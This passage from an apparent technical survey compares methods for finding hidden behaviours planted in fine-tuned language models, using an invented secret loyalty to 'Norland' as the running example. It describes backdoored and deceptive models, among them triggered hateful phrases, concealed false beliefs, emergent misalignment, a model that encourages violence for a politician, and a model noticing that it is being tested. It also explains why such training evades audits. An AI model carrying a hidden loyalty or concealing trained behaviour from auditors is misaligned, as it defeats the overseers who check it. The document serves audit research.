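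Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $a$ at zero (the function $\sigma$ typically turns negative values into zeros). Because only a few entries can be active for any token, each entry, which researchers call a feature, tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to compare collections of text, and Kempf and colleagues adapted their method. It doesn't look inside either of the models under audit. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads all the responses, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features records which concepts it finds there:

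1. The reader goes through each prompt and response. For each feature, the software keeps the highest value that it reaches anywhere in the response.
2. The software works out the share of each model's responses in which the feature is active, and ranks the features by the gap between the two shares.
3. Gemini labels the leading features after seeing some passages that activate them and some that don't.
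4. Gemini combines the labels into 40 descriptions.

Jiang and colleagues showed the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because the meaning of a response like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

Step 2 again ranks by the difference of proportions, which favours whatever is common. Norland's gap is 1.8 percentage points, while using bullet points in 60% of responses instead of 40% gives a gap of 20. The autoencoder may also have no feature for Norland, since a small country can share one with its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the features, and suggest that the rest may be missing because the supplier had removed many harmful ones. The method's advantage is its lower cost, because the software can reuse the recorded features in every later comparison. In their tests,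 producing descriptions with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

An auditor with more access can train the autoencoder on the models' own probabilities or activations. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses words in context together with the probability that each of two models gave to each word. It found, for example, that chat-tuned models were better than their base versions at predicting certain kinds of dialogue. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* trains a crosscoder on both models' internal activations. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn what the models share, so the researchers reserved some features for each model alone. On artificial data, this recovered more of the true differences but also produced more false ones. The researchers consider this worthwhile for safety audits, and it probably is if checking a lead takes little effort.

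### Accuracy and frequency

To test the descriptions, Kempf and colleagues used 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge model read a description and the two responses in random order. It then chose the response that fitted better, or neither. The judge did not know which model the description was supposed to fit. If it chose the expected model $c$ times and the other model $w$ times over $n$ prompts, then

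$$\text{frequency}=\frac{c+w}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+w}$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model when it does. Earlier work had mostly used one combined score:

$$\frac{c-w}{n}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

A description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.1, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. A description of a hidden loyalty would look more like the first, so the combined score is the wrong way to rank descriptions for an audit.

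Norland would probably appear in 12 tuned responses and 3 base responses on the held-out prompts. Those counts would give an accuracy of 80%, a frequency of 3% and a combined score of 0.018. Dunlap and colleagues discard any trait that scores below 0.05 on an equivalent measure, so their system would drop Norland even if it had proposed Norland as a trait.

### Risky advice and a missed assumption

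One of the models was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another model was gemma-2-9b-it, fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The table gives shortened versions of some of the descriptions, with the combined score calculated from the other two columns.

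| Tuned model | Description | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Much shorter responses | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen | Invents facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Qwen | Harmful advice presented as a simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Qwen | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
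| Gemma | Much shorter responses | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% | 0.79 |
| Gemma | Repeats itself | Language model | 94.1% | 13.6% | 0.12 |
| Gemma | Invents facts | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 |

Both methods found Qwen's harmful advice. The plainest description of it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, presumably because few WildChat users had asked for advice that could go badly wrong. Its combined score is less than a twentieth of the score for short responses. An auditor would still notice "dangerous or harmful" because the words are alarming. "Mentions Norland more often" has the same kind of numbers, but its wording would not alarm an auditor.

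Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each description would be if it were true. These ratings would not reliably bring such leads to the top. The plain description of harmful advice got only 2.67 out of 5, less than the one about invented facts. A clumsy description from the autoencoder, that the tuned model used more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harm, got 4.33.

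The most conspicuous change in Qwen was that its average response fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, which had no obvious connection to finance. Short responses are a false lead, and they can also hide a real one. If fine-tuning by Norland's supporters had the same side effect, their model's 200-word responses would shrink to about 27 words. At 120 uses per million words, it would mention Norland about three times in 1,000 responses, compared with six for the base model. The tuned model would still use the name four times as often per word, but a sign test on responses would point towards the base model. Cutting the base model's responses to 27 words would be an unfair comparison, because it would set the openings of its answers against the tuned model's complete ones. A better remedy is to collect about seven times as many answers from the tuned model and compare rates per word, resampling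 whole prompts to allow for clumping.

Neither method found Gemma's assumption that the user is female. Both detected real changes, mainly shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken responses, but these were by-products of the fine-tuning. The training had worked, since the model assumed a female user when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" Kempf and colleagues judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. They sampled 200 responses to each of these from both models and found that fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The result was the same with 513 more promising prompts chosen from nearly 20,000.

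The judge's inconsistency was part of the problem. The tuned model wrote two articles about packing for Morocco that both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Favouritism would be at least as hard to judge. A paragraph on Norland's economic growth could be flattery or a fair summary, and inconsistent judgements will make a small difference harder to detect.

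Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted behaviour to find. Both methods picked up a change in formatting, which the researchers confirmed by searching the text directly. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had put the frequency of the description about tables at 11.4%, close to the measured rise. Names, like formatting, are easy to count, so once a description mentions Norland, the auditor can stop using the judge and go back to counting responses.

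### Thirty-six injected personas

Kempf and colleagues mixed all subjects together. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, separate them before writing any descriptions:

1. They sort the prompts into groups of related prompts, called contexts, using either existing categories or the similarity of embeddings.
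2. For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and writes one description of how they differ. The instructions ask for differences in content more than in style.
3. A cheaper model tests the description on held-out prompts from the same context. It sees one response at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the description of one model rather than the other.
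4. A rank test decides whether the scores separate the two models, with the false discovery rate held at 5% across all the descriptions.

They report the strength of the separation as AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose $s_T$ is the score of a random response from the tuned model and $s_B$ that of a random response from the base model, with high scores meaning a better match to the description of the tuned model. Then

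$$\text{AUC}=P(s_T>s_B)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_T=s_B)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every tuned response scores above every base response.

In the main test, both models were the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but one received an extra instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. There were 36 of these personas, including a political conservative, a believer in Hinduism and someone who wants power. Each persona also had a context, a set of statements that such a person might agree with, and the prompts asked whether the model would make each statement itself. Pope and colleagues counted a persona as recovered if at least one of the other 35 contexts led to a description that matched it. They ran the test four times for each persona and recovered it every time. On average, 65% of the other contexts led to a match.

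In one example, a persona affected an answer on another subject. Asked about a statement that same-sex attraction is natural, the ordinary model answered as a neutral AI and cited current science, while the model with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas, the Puranas and right conduct. GPT-5 described this as answering from a Hindu point of view, and the judge counted that description as a match.

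This result is impressive, but the task was much easier than finding a secret loyalty. The instruction applied to every response, the prompts asked for opinions, which are likely to reveal a persona, and nobody had trained the model to hide anything. A planted loyalty that appears in 24 of 1,000 answers gives GPT-5 far less evidence. A random batch of 20 tuned responses would have about a 38% chance of mentioning Norland at all, and a batch that did would usually mention it in just one response.

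Some personas were hard to recover even under these conditions. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10% of the off-target contexts, probably because Gemini tended to avoid that role, while a desire to influence the world appeared in 88%. The choice of prompts mattered just as much. Prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas, but prompts about political conservatism revealed only 41%. Few people would have predicted this difference, which is a good reason for an auditor to use many kinds of prompts.

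More worryingly, roughly a third of the descriptions that passed the held-out test failed to identify the persona. Of the off-target contexts, 98.8% produced a description that passed, but only 65% led to a match. The descriptions that did not match mostly captured something related but vaguer. Their average AUC within the context was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matching ones, and the scores varied enough for the two groups to overlap. Pope and colleagues could separate the groups because they knew the correct personas, but an auditor with 35 well-supported descriptions could not tell from the AUC which dozen had failed to identify the persona.

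The answers were also somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 60 descriptions by hand and agreed with each other on 77% of them, about as often as they agreed with the judge model.

AUC has another drawback for a rare behaviour, because it includes all the responses in which nothing happens. If the tuned model names Norland in 2.4% of its responses and the base model in 0.6%, and the scores for all the other responses are uninformative, then the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference, or 0.509. Qwen's harmful advice, at 3.4% against nothing, would get 0.517 on the same assumption. With $N$ test responses split evenly between the models, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

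$$0.5+\frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for a single one-sided test at 5% and larger after correction for multiple tests. Even with 400 responses per description, the weakest descriptions to pass in these experiments scored about 0.57. A loyalty spread thinly over all subjects would therefore fail, even if it were as clear-cut as Qwen's advice.

Sorting the prompts by topic helps considerably. If all the mentions of Norland come from 100 prompts on foreign policy, the tuned model names it in 24% of its responses to those prompts and the base model in 6%, which raises the AUC to 0.59. That AUC is borderline with 200 test responses. GPT-5 would also see about five tuned responses naming Norland in its batch of 20, and might well include the name in its description.

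### A drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then compared models before and after real changes. One was reasoning distillation, in which a smaller model, here Llama 3.1 8B, learns from the worked-out reasoning of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. On 135 contexts from the same collection of persona statements, an average of 108 descriptions passed, with an average AUC of 0.74. The distilled model kept to the question, reasoned step by step, called itself an AI without personal goals and rejected harmful statements more consistently. The reasoning was expected, but the better behaviour was less so and may come from DeepSeek's own training.

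These descriptions show more than a questionnaire would. On statements expressing narcissism, the model's probability of agreeing rose by only 0.04, yet the description for that context had an AUC of 0.90. The original model had bluntly agreed or disagreed and added anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled model analysed the terms and the social consequences. Loyalty could change in the same way. A model might still decline to call Norland the best country in the world but write everything else about the country in a new tone.

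Knowledge editing gave the result that should most concern an auditor. The researchers made ten edits to Llama 3 8B using ROME, a technique that replaces a single fact by directly changing a model's weights. One edit made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. The edits changed the model's agreement with the persona statements by only about 0.015 on average. But the edited model often stopped addressing the question and wrote about politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. When given the openings of sentences from Wikipedia, it described entertainers as political figures with Soviet or Albanian connections.

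Nobody trained the model to favour Albania, but someone looking for an unknown principal would think they had found one. The tuned model keeps bringing up a few countries in answers to unrelated prompts, and the difference holds on held-out data. Log-odds would probably rank "Albania" high on a list of names too. Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to the edits spilling over into other subjects, and none of the ten edited facts mentions Belarus. A held-out test can show that a difference is real, but not that someone planted it. The controlled swap would be decisive here, because a model that only mentions Albania more often should not judge an Albanian port deal more favourably than a Bulgarian one.

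The method can also find almost nothing. When Llama 2 7B was compared with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 persona contexts produced a description that passed. Only the Wikipedia openings showed a consistent change, with the new version giving vaguer, less complete and less accurate answers. This is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but the number of discoveries depends on the model that scores the responses. For knowledge editing, the average number of descriptions that passed per set of prompts fell from 29 to 14 when a Gemini model replaced the usual Qwen model as the scorer.

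A description that passes can still be partly false. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one statement, and Pope and colleagues warn that some clauses may be inaccurate. For example, "Writes shorter answers, uses fewer headings and speaks warmly of Norland" could pass just because the answers are shorter, even if the other two claims are false. The pipeline also summarises the descriptions by theme, which separates the claims again, but it doesn't test the themes. An auditor should therefore split each description into single claims and test them one at a time, which is affordable at about nine US cents per description.

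### Looking past the side effects

Side effects outrank the planted behaviour because they appear in more responses, and some are bizarre. When Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Next, which handles images as well as text, with the language model it was built from, the leading difference was that the tuned model added stray words. It might refuse a request normally and then add a fragment beginning with "nobody". A name that appeared for the same reason would be convincing but false evidence of who the principal is.

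Telling the proposing model what to look for helps a little. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues generated pairs of text collections that differed completely in one respect, such as language, and less sharply in another, such as topic. They wanted the model to find the less obvious difference. When its proposals were checked, GPT-4 found that difference 27% of the time if the prompt stated what kind of difference they wanted, and 15% if it didn't. An auditor could similarly ask which people, companies or states the tuned model treats more favourably, without naming any. But a language model asked to find favouritism will usually report some. Asking it to compare two separate samples from the base model would show how much favouritism it reports when there is none.

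Another option is to ask for new differences once the obvious ones are known. Pope and colleagues' pipeline periodically summarises the themes it has already found and prompts GPT-5 for different ones. For the distilled model, turning this step off raised the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.76 but made the descriptions more repetitive. An auditor should accept the lower scores, because repeated descriptions of the same difference, such as short answers, reveal nothing new.

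Dunlap and colleagues instead look for new traits in the pairs of responses they cannot yet tell apart using the traits already found. That suits their aim of distinguishing models, but it would hinder an auditor. If length alone identified the tuned model in 94% of pairs, only one or two of the 24 responses mentioning Norland would be in the remaining pairs.

The autoencoder can be used to look for the activation condition itself. Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of features that have largely unrelated labels but occur together more often than chance would explain. They hid ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered the combinations, whereas a language model reading the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. In the training data of a model called Tulu 3,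 the search led to mathematics prompts with a particular format, which triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the model's responses.

An auditor could record features of the prompts and the responses separately and look for pairs that are linked only in the tuned model, such as an angry user and praise for a government. Ten texts in 1,000 is encouragingly few, fewer than the responses that mention Norland. But an autoencoder with 65,536 features allows about four billion pairs of a prompt feature and a response feature, so many will look linked by chance. The auditor would have to test any promising pair on new prompts that contain the suspected trigger.

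## Comparing next-token scores: Diff Mining

All the methods so far start from text that the models have written, but a name can become much more likely without appearing in that text. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability at every position from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. In 200,000 sampled tokens, an auditor would expect to see it 0.2 times from the base model and twice from the tuned one. The tuned sample has a 14% chance of not containing it, and two uses in the tuned sample against none in the base sample would be weaker evidence than the five uses of "theodolite". To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 words, the auditor would need about 2.6 million tokens from each model.

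The logits show the same change directly. If $\ell^v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the base and tuned models' probabilities, then at any position in a text

$$\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}-\ell^v_{\text{base}}=\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every token at that position. A tenfold rise adds about 2.3 to the difference, whether the token is common or rare. The models don't have to write anything, so luck in sampling plays no part. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ beyond the reach of plain sampling, and this token would start below that range's upper end and finish right at it. Kempf and colleagues point out that no comparison of outputs can find a difference that never shows in them, but logits at least extend the search to words that a model almost never writes.

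The comparison needs both models' scores for the whole vocabulary on the same text, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute these scores. Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text or the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and a name with a probability of one in a hundred thousand will hardly ever be among them. Kocher and colleagues suggest estimating the missing scores by sampling many completions of the same prompt, but this brings back much of the sampling that using logits was supposed to avoid.

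### Counting the most raised tokens

Kocher and colleagues call their method Diff Mining. It runs both models over the openings of ordinary web pages:

1. Take $N$ texts and keep the first $T$ tokens of each. At every position, subtract the base model's logit from the tuned model's for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, which gives $\Delta^v(x)$, where $x$ is the text up to that point.
2. At position $t$ of text $n$, keep the set $S^{(n,t)}$ of the $K$ tokens with the largest differences.
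3. Count how often each token is in these sets:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

4. List the $K$ tokens with the highest counts.

The suggested defaults are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and $K=100$, or 30,000 positions in all. If the differences were noise and the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens, each token would reach the top 100 at about 23 positions. In a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, "cake" had a higher logit than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. The average difference was 2.94, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 19. "Applied", a less relevant word, was higher at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. Kocher and colleagues got steady results as long as they used a few hundred texts, about ten positions in each and a $K$ of at least 100. Ranking tokens by their mean or median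 difference mostly produced noise.

Counting positions favours tokens whose logits rise everywhere. Suppose that "Norland" is a single token and its logit rises only in text about foreign affairs, which makes up 1% of the positions, or 300. It can then reach the top 100 at 1% of positions at most. In one of the published lists, the hundredth token was in the top 100 at 4.9% of positions, so Norland would miss that list however much its logit rose. The choice of reference text therefore matters as much here as the choice of prompts in a sample contrast.

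A single list also mixes together everything that the fine-tuning changed. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a table $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, fill in the $K$ largest positive differences in each row, and set everything else to zero. The software then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

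$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens, with a weight for each token, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. Tokens whose scores rise at the same positions end up in the same group, much as a topic model groups words that appear in the same documents.

They tried this on a model trained on false claims about two subjects, cake baking and a supposed habit among programmers of writing "ignore below" above messy code. With five groups, the first contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking and cooking. The second had "Script", "Code" and "guard", which probably came from invented product names such as CodeGuard in the training documents. The other three reflected form more than subject. One was nearly all fragments of capitalised words from the documents' headings, another was mostly word endings in English and Portuguese, and the last contained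 assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

This is a promising way to separate a name from style words if their scores rise at different positions. But someone has to choose the number of groups, and the fit minimises squared error over the whole table, so a name whose score rises at 1% of positions is unlikely to get its own group.

### Cake baking with unrelated text mixed in

The main comparison is with an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced. It uses the activations inside the two models instead of their final scores. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 web texts and took the activations $h$ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Averaging the difference over all the texts gives one vector for each position $j$:

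$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

They turned these vectors into words in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the vector, skipping the remaining layers. Patchscope inserts the vector into a short, meaningless prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds the vector to the tuned model's activations while it writes. When they steered a model with a hidden preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke included cats.

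An AI agent given these results and five questions to each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent given 50 questions but none of these results did so for 39%. Under a stricter standard that required more specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models with web text mixed into their fine-tuning data, because such mixing had weakened Minder and colleagues' results. They used versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake claims, with the added web text ranging from none to twice the amount of cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent that saw Diff Mining's list described the fine-tuning better.

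The comparison somewhat favoured Diff Mining because it used the logit-lens version of the older method, and Minder and colleagues had reported better results from Patchscope. It also covered one small model and one subject.

The share of relevant tokens is also a weak measure because the judge that marked each token had a detailed description of the fine-tuning. One cake-baking list had "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision", "Cocktail" and "Frozen" in its top twenty. "Frozen" looks relevant to a reader who knows that the documents recommended butter straight from the freezer, but a reader without that information might guess that the fine-tuning was about bartending. The agent's score is better evidence, because the agent saw the list without the description and only the grader had the answer.

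### Hidden beliefs, cats and a forbidden word

The most impressive result comes from an auditing exercise on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Using ordinary web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first, appearing in the top 100 at 61% of positions. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth at 14.9%, and "chocolate" ranked eighth at 12.5%.

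Each token indicates the subject of a belief but not its content. The belief about Kotlin was that reward models penalise one feature of the language, which nobody could work out from the word "Kotlin" alone. The researchers also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. Since the beliefs covered programming, chemistry, cooking, law and much else, a list of ordinary nouns would match a few by chance. Matching the tokens from an unrelated fine-tune against the same beliefs would show how many chance matches to expect.

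An auditor looking for a principal, however, mostly needs the subject. If "Norland" ranked fifth, the auditor could start the controlled swap, replacing Norland with a comparable state. The token alone wouldn't show whether the model favours Norland or is hostile to it, but the swap would.

Different reference texts revealed different beliefs. On a multilingual collection, the top token was "color", and the list also included "gold", "verde" and "violet", matching the belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. On school mathematics problems, "odds" and "probability" rose instead, matching a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. Neither "color" nor "odds" had been among the top fifty tokens on web pages.

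An auditor should therefore make separate lists for several kinds of text, such as business news, election coverage and foreign news. If Norland's logit rises throughout the foreign news, Norland can appear near the top of that list even though it is missing from the general one. This is the same remedy as scoring answers to one group of prompts at a time. But if the loyalty depends on what a user has said, web pages may never meet the activation condition, so the auditor should also use conversations.

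Two smaller experiments are relevant to cases where the training data or the model's answers never mention the principal. In the first, a model had learned to love cats only from number sequences written by another model that loved cats. Its list still began with "cats". A fragment of computer code came second, and "cat", "kitten", "animal" and "kitty" filled the rest of the top six. So Diff Mining can find a preference that inspecting the training data would have missed, at least when the preference is for something with as many related words as cats.

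In the second, the model played a guessing game in which it gave hints about the secret word "smile" without ever saying it. The top twenty tokens included "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs", but not "smile". An auditor would probably have concluded that the model had learned about photography. Training a model never to name Norland could produce a similar list, with the capital, the president and the neighbouring states but not the country itself. It would be worth reversing the subtraction to see which tokens fell most, because training against saying a word should push its logit down.

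### Names in fragments

A more basic problem is that vocabularies usually split rare names into several tokens. If "Norland" becomes "Nor" and "land", the first token also begins Norway, Norman and Norfolk. Suppose that "Nor" has a probability of 100 in a million in the base model and that Norland accounts for one of those 100. If Norland becomes ten times as likely, the probability of "Nor" rises only to 109 in a million. The logit difference is then 0.09, instead of the 2.3 it would be if Norland were a single token, and "Nor" will fall far outside the top 100. The second token doesn't help, because "land" rises only directly after "Nor", which ordinary text seldom contains.

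With a candidate in mind, the auditor can score the whole name by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(\text{Norland}\mid x)=P(\text{Nor}\mid x)\,P(\text{land}\mid x,\text{Nor})$$

This restores the full tenfold rise, and an auditor could score 2,000 candidates this way on many texts without sampling any output. But it requires a list of names. Without one, the auditor could add each possible first piece to the end of a text and see which next tokens become more likely. After "Nor", the probability of "land" would rise from 1% to about 9%, a logit difference of 2.2. Trying all 128,000 tokens as the first piece is straightforward but takes a lot of computation.

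The lists also contain a lot of noise. More than half of the top ten for the "smile" model were dashes, most of them joined to a word such as "you" or "it". The web-text list for the 52 beliefs included single digits and words such as "for", "in" and "to". These are easy to ignore. Pornographic and vulgar words often rose when Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training, probably because chat training had suppressed them and raw web text brought them back. These words are easy to recognise too, but the same process could also affect political names. Developers train chat models to be careful about politics, and if raw text undid some of that caution, the names of well-known politicians could rise together even if the model was not loyal to any of them. An auditor who found one politician on the list should check whether that politician's rivals had risen as much.

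### Why these models are easy to read

Minder and colleagues attribute the unrealistically strong traces that narrow training leaves to training documents that all share a topic. If every document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, including when the text is about something else.

They tested this explanation by removing the average difference. While the tuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activations along the difference vector with the original model's. On the cake documents and two similar sets, the tuned model's predictions got worse, as expected if the constant signal had been helping. On unrelated web text, the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models improved, which suggests that the signal was a form of overfitting. The Gemma model's predictions did not improve, possibly because its activations had changed so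 much that any replacement disrupted them.

A model trained to have a realistic loyalty would also be trained on other material. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding even 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. In the smallest Llama model, the traces disappeared with 4,000 added, although that model had also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. Diff Mining works better on mixed data, but mixing in random web pages still leaves all the planted material on one subject and in one style.

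In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also varied how the model acquired the behaviour. They gave small models one of three habits: believing the false cake facts, preferring Italian dishes when discussing food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they built the habit into the data for a model's original preference training, where it learns to choose better answers over worse ones. These models were often harder to interpret than models trained afterwards on a separate set of examples. Models that learned the habit by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still.

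The study didn't test Diff Mining, but one of its four methods applied the logit lens to activation differences. The Italian food habit resembles a loyalty more than the false cake facts do, because it is a preference that shows only when a certain subject comes up. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the Activation Difference Lens as a quality check and treats a model organism as less natural if the resulting tokens reveal what someone planted in it.

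An independent test of Diff Mining had similar results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several methods on five versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours that only certain prompts trigger. One version, for example, was negative about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the original five. But when the training also kept the model close to its base on ordinary prompts, the words that revealed the behaviour fell far down the lists of both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens. A direct comparison of the models' weights still ranked those words near the top, though other changes could make that method fail. The paper checks the ranks of words that the researchers chose beforehand, so it doesn't show whether an auditor would recognise them.

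The most serious objection to using Diff Mining to find secret loyalties is that someone who planted a loyalty would want to keep it out of ordinary conversations. The better they succeed, the less there is to find in ordinary text.

### Amplifying the difference

Logit differences can also make rare behaviour common enough to read. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes how to write text from an exaggerated version of the tuned model. Before each token, the software computes

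$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{tuned}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{tuned}}-\ell_{\text{base}})$$

for the whole vocabulary and samples from the result. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation. With $\alpha=1$, every change that fine-tuning made happens twice over. A token that had gone from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand goes on to about one in ten thousand, and 200,000 tokens would contain it 20 times instead of twice.

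In the invented audit, amplification would turn Norland's fourfold rise into a sixteenfold one. The amplified model would mention Norland about 96 times in 200,000 words, against 6 for the base model, and would use "however" about 1,600 times, against 900. Norland's log-odds score would rise from 3.0 to 6.9, well above the Bonferroni threshold, but "however" would still rank first, at 13.6. Ranking words by the lower end of a confidence interval for the ratio works better. With intervals widened to allow for comparing 20,000 words, the lower end is 2.2 for Norland and 1.5 for "however". Norland needed 4,000 prompts to rank above "however" without amplification, but 1,000 are enough with it if the mentions are spread thinly across the responses.

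Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts when asked what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. Amplification with $\alpha$ at only 0.3 raised this to once in 30. Goodfire also tested a model with a planted trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. The phrase appeared in one in 5,000 responses to prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but only because the training was slightly imperfect. Goodfire notes that a perfectly trained version would never produce the phrase without its trigger.

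Amplification also works on a large commercial model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a comparison with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, on scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. When amplified, the new model remarked more often, and earlier in its response, that the situation looked like a test. It also became blunter, sometimes opening its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Nobody had planted either trait. Amplifying a suspect model in the same way would exaggerate harmless changes along with any loyalty, and would make a drift like the one towards Albania very conspicuous.

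If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire used 20 for a model near the start of its training, where the differences were tiny, but recommends smaller values as the differences grow. Kocher and colleagues think Diff Mining has an advantage here, because some tokens are so unlikely that amplification would make the text incoherent before it made them appear. Diff Mining uses the tokens' scores on fixed text, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

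The same value of $\alpha$ can also be mild for one fine-tune and extreme for another. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) suggest measuring amplification strength by the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model instead. For six fine-tunes of one model, the curves of failure rate against KL divergence roughly coincided. An auditor comparing several suspect models should amplify each to the same KL divergence.

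The amplified text overstates how often a behaviour occurs, and Goodfire warns against using it to measure frequency. Reichherzer and colleagues recover the true rate in two ways. One extends the trend in the amplified failure rate back to the ordinary model. The other gives each amplified response $y_i$ that shows the behaviour a weight, according to how likely the ordinary model was to write it:

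$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\text{ shows it}}\frac{p_{\text{ordinary}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{amplified}}(y_i)}$$

Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, which can take hundreds of thousands of responses for the rarest failures. They studied failures that fine-tuning had made rarer, whereas fine-tuning makes a planted loyalty more common. The method also needs a definite behaviour to count, so it becomes useful only when the auditor has a candidate such as Norland. Even with a candidate, the controlled swap should use the ordinary tuned model, because amplification could make a slight, innocent difference in tone between two countries look like devotion to one of them.

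## A model secretly loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's models don't show their loyalty in ordinary conversation. But when a user's extreme views would help the chosen politician, the models encourage the user to act on those views, even violently. The three main models are versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights (1.5B, 7B and 32B). In the examples in Lamerton and Roger's earlier write-up, the politician is a sitting head of state, about whom the base model would already have learned a lot.

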